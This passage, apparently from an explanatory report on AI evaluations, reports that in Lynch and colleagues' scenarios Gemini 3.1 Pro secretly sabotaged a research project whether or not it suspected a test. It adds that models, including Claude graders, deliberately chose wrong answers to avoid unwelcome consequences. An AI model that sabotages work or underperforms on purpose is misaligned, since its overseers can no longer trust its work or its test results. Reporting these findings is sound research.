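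A model that suspects it is being tested may still misbehave. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a research project in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible evaluation, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. There were too few runs to show a difference. A model may also score low deliberately, choosing a wrong answer because it expects the correct one to have unwelcome consequences, as the Claude graders did.
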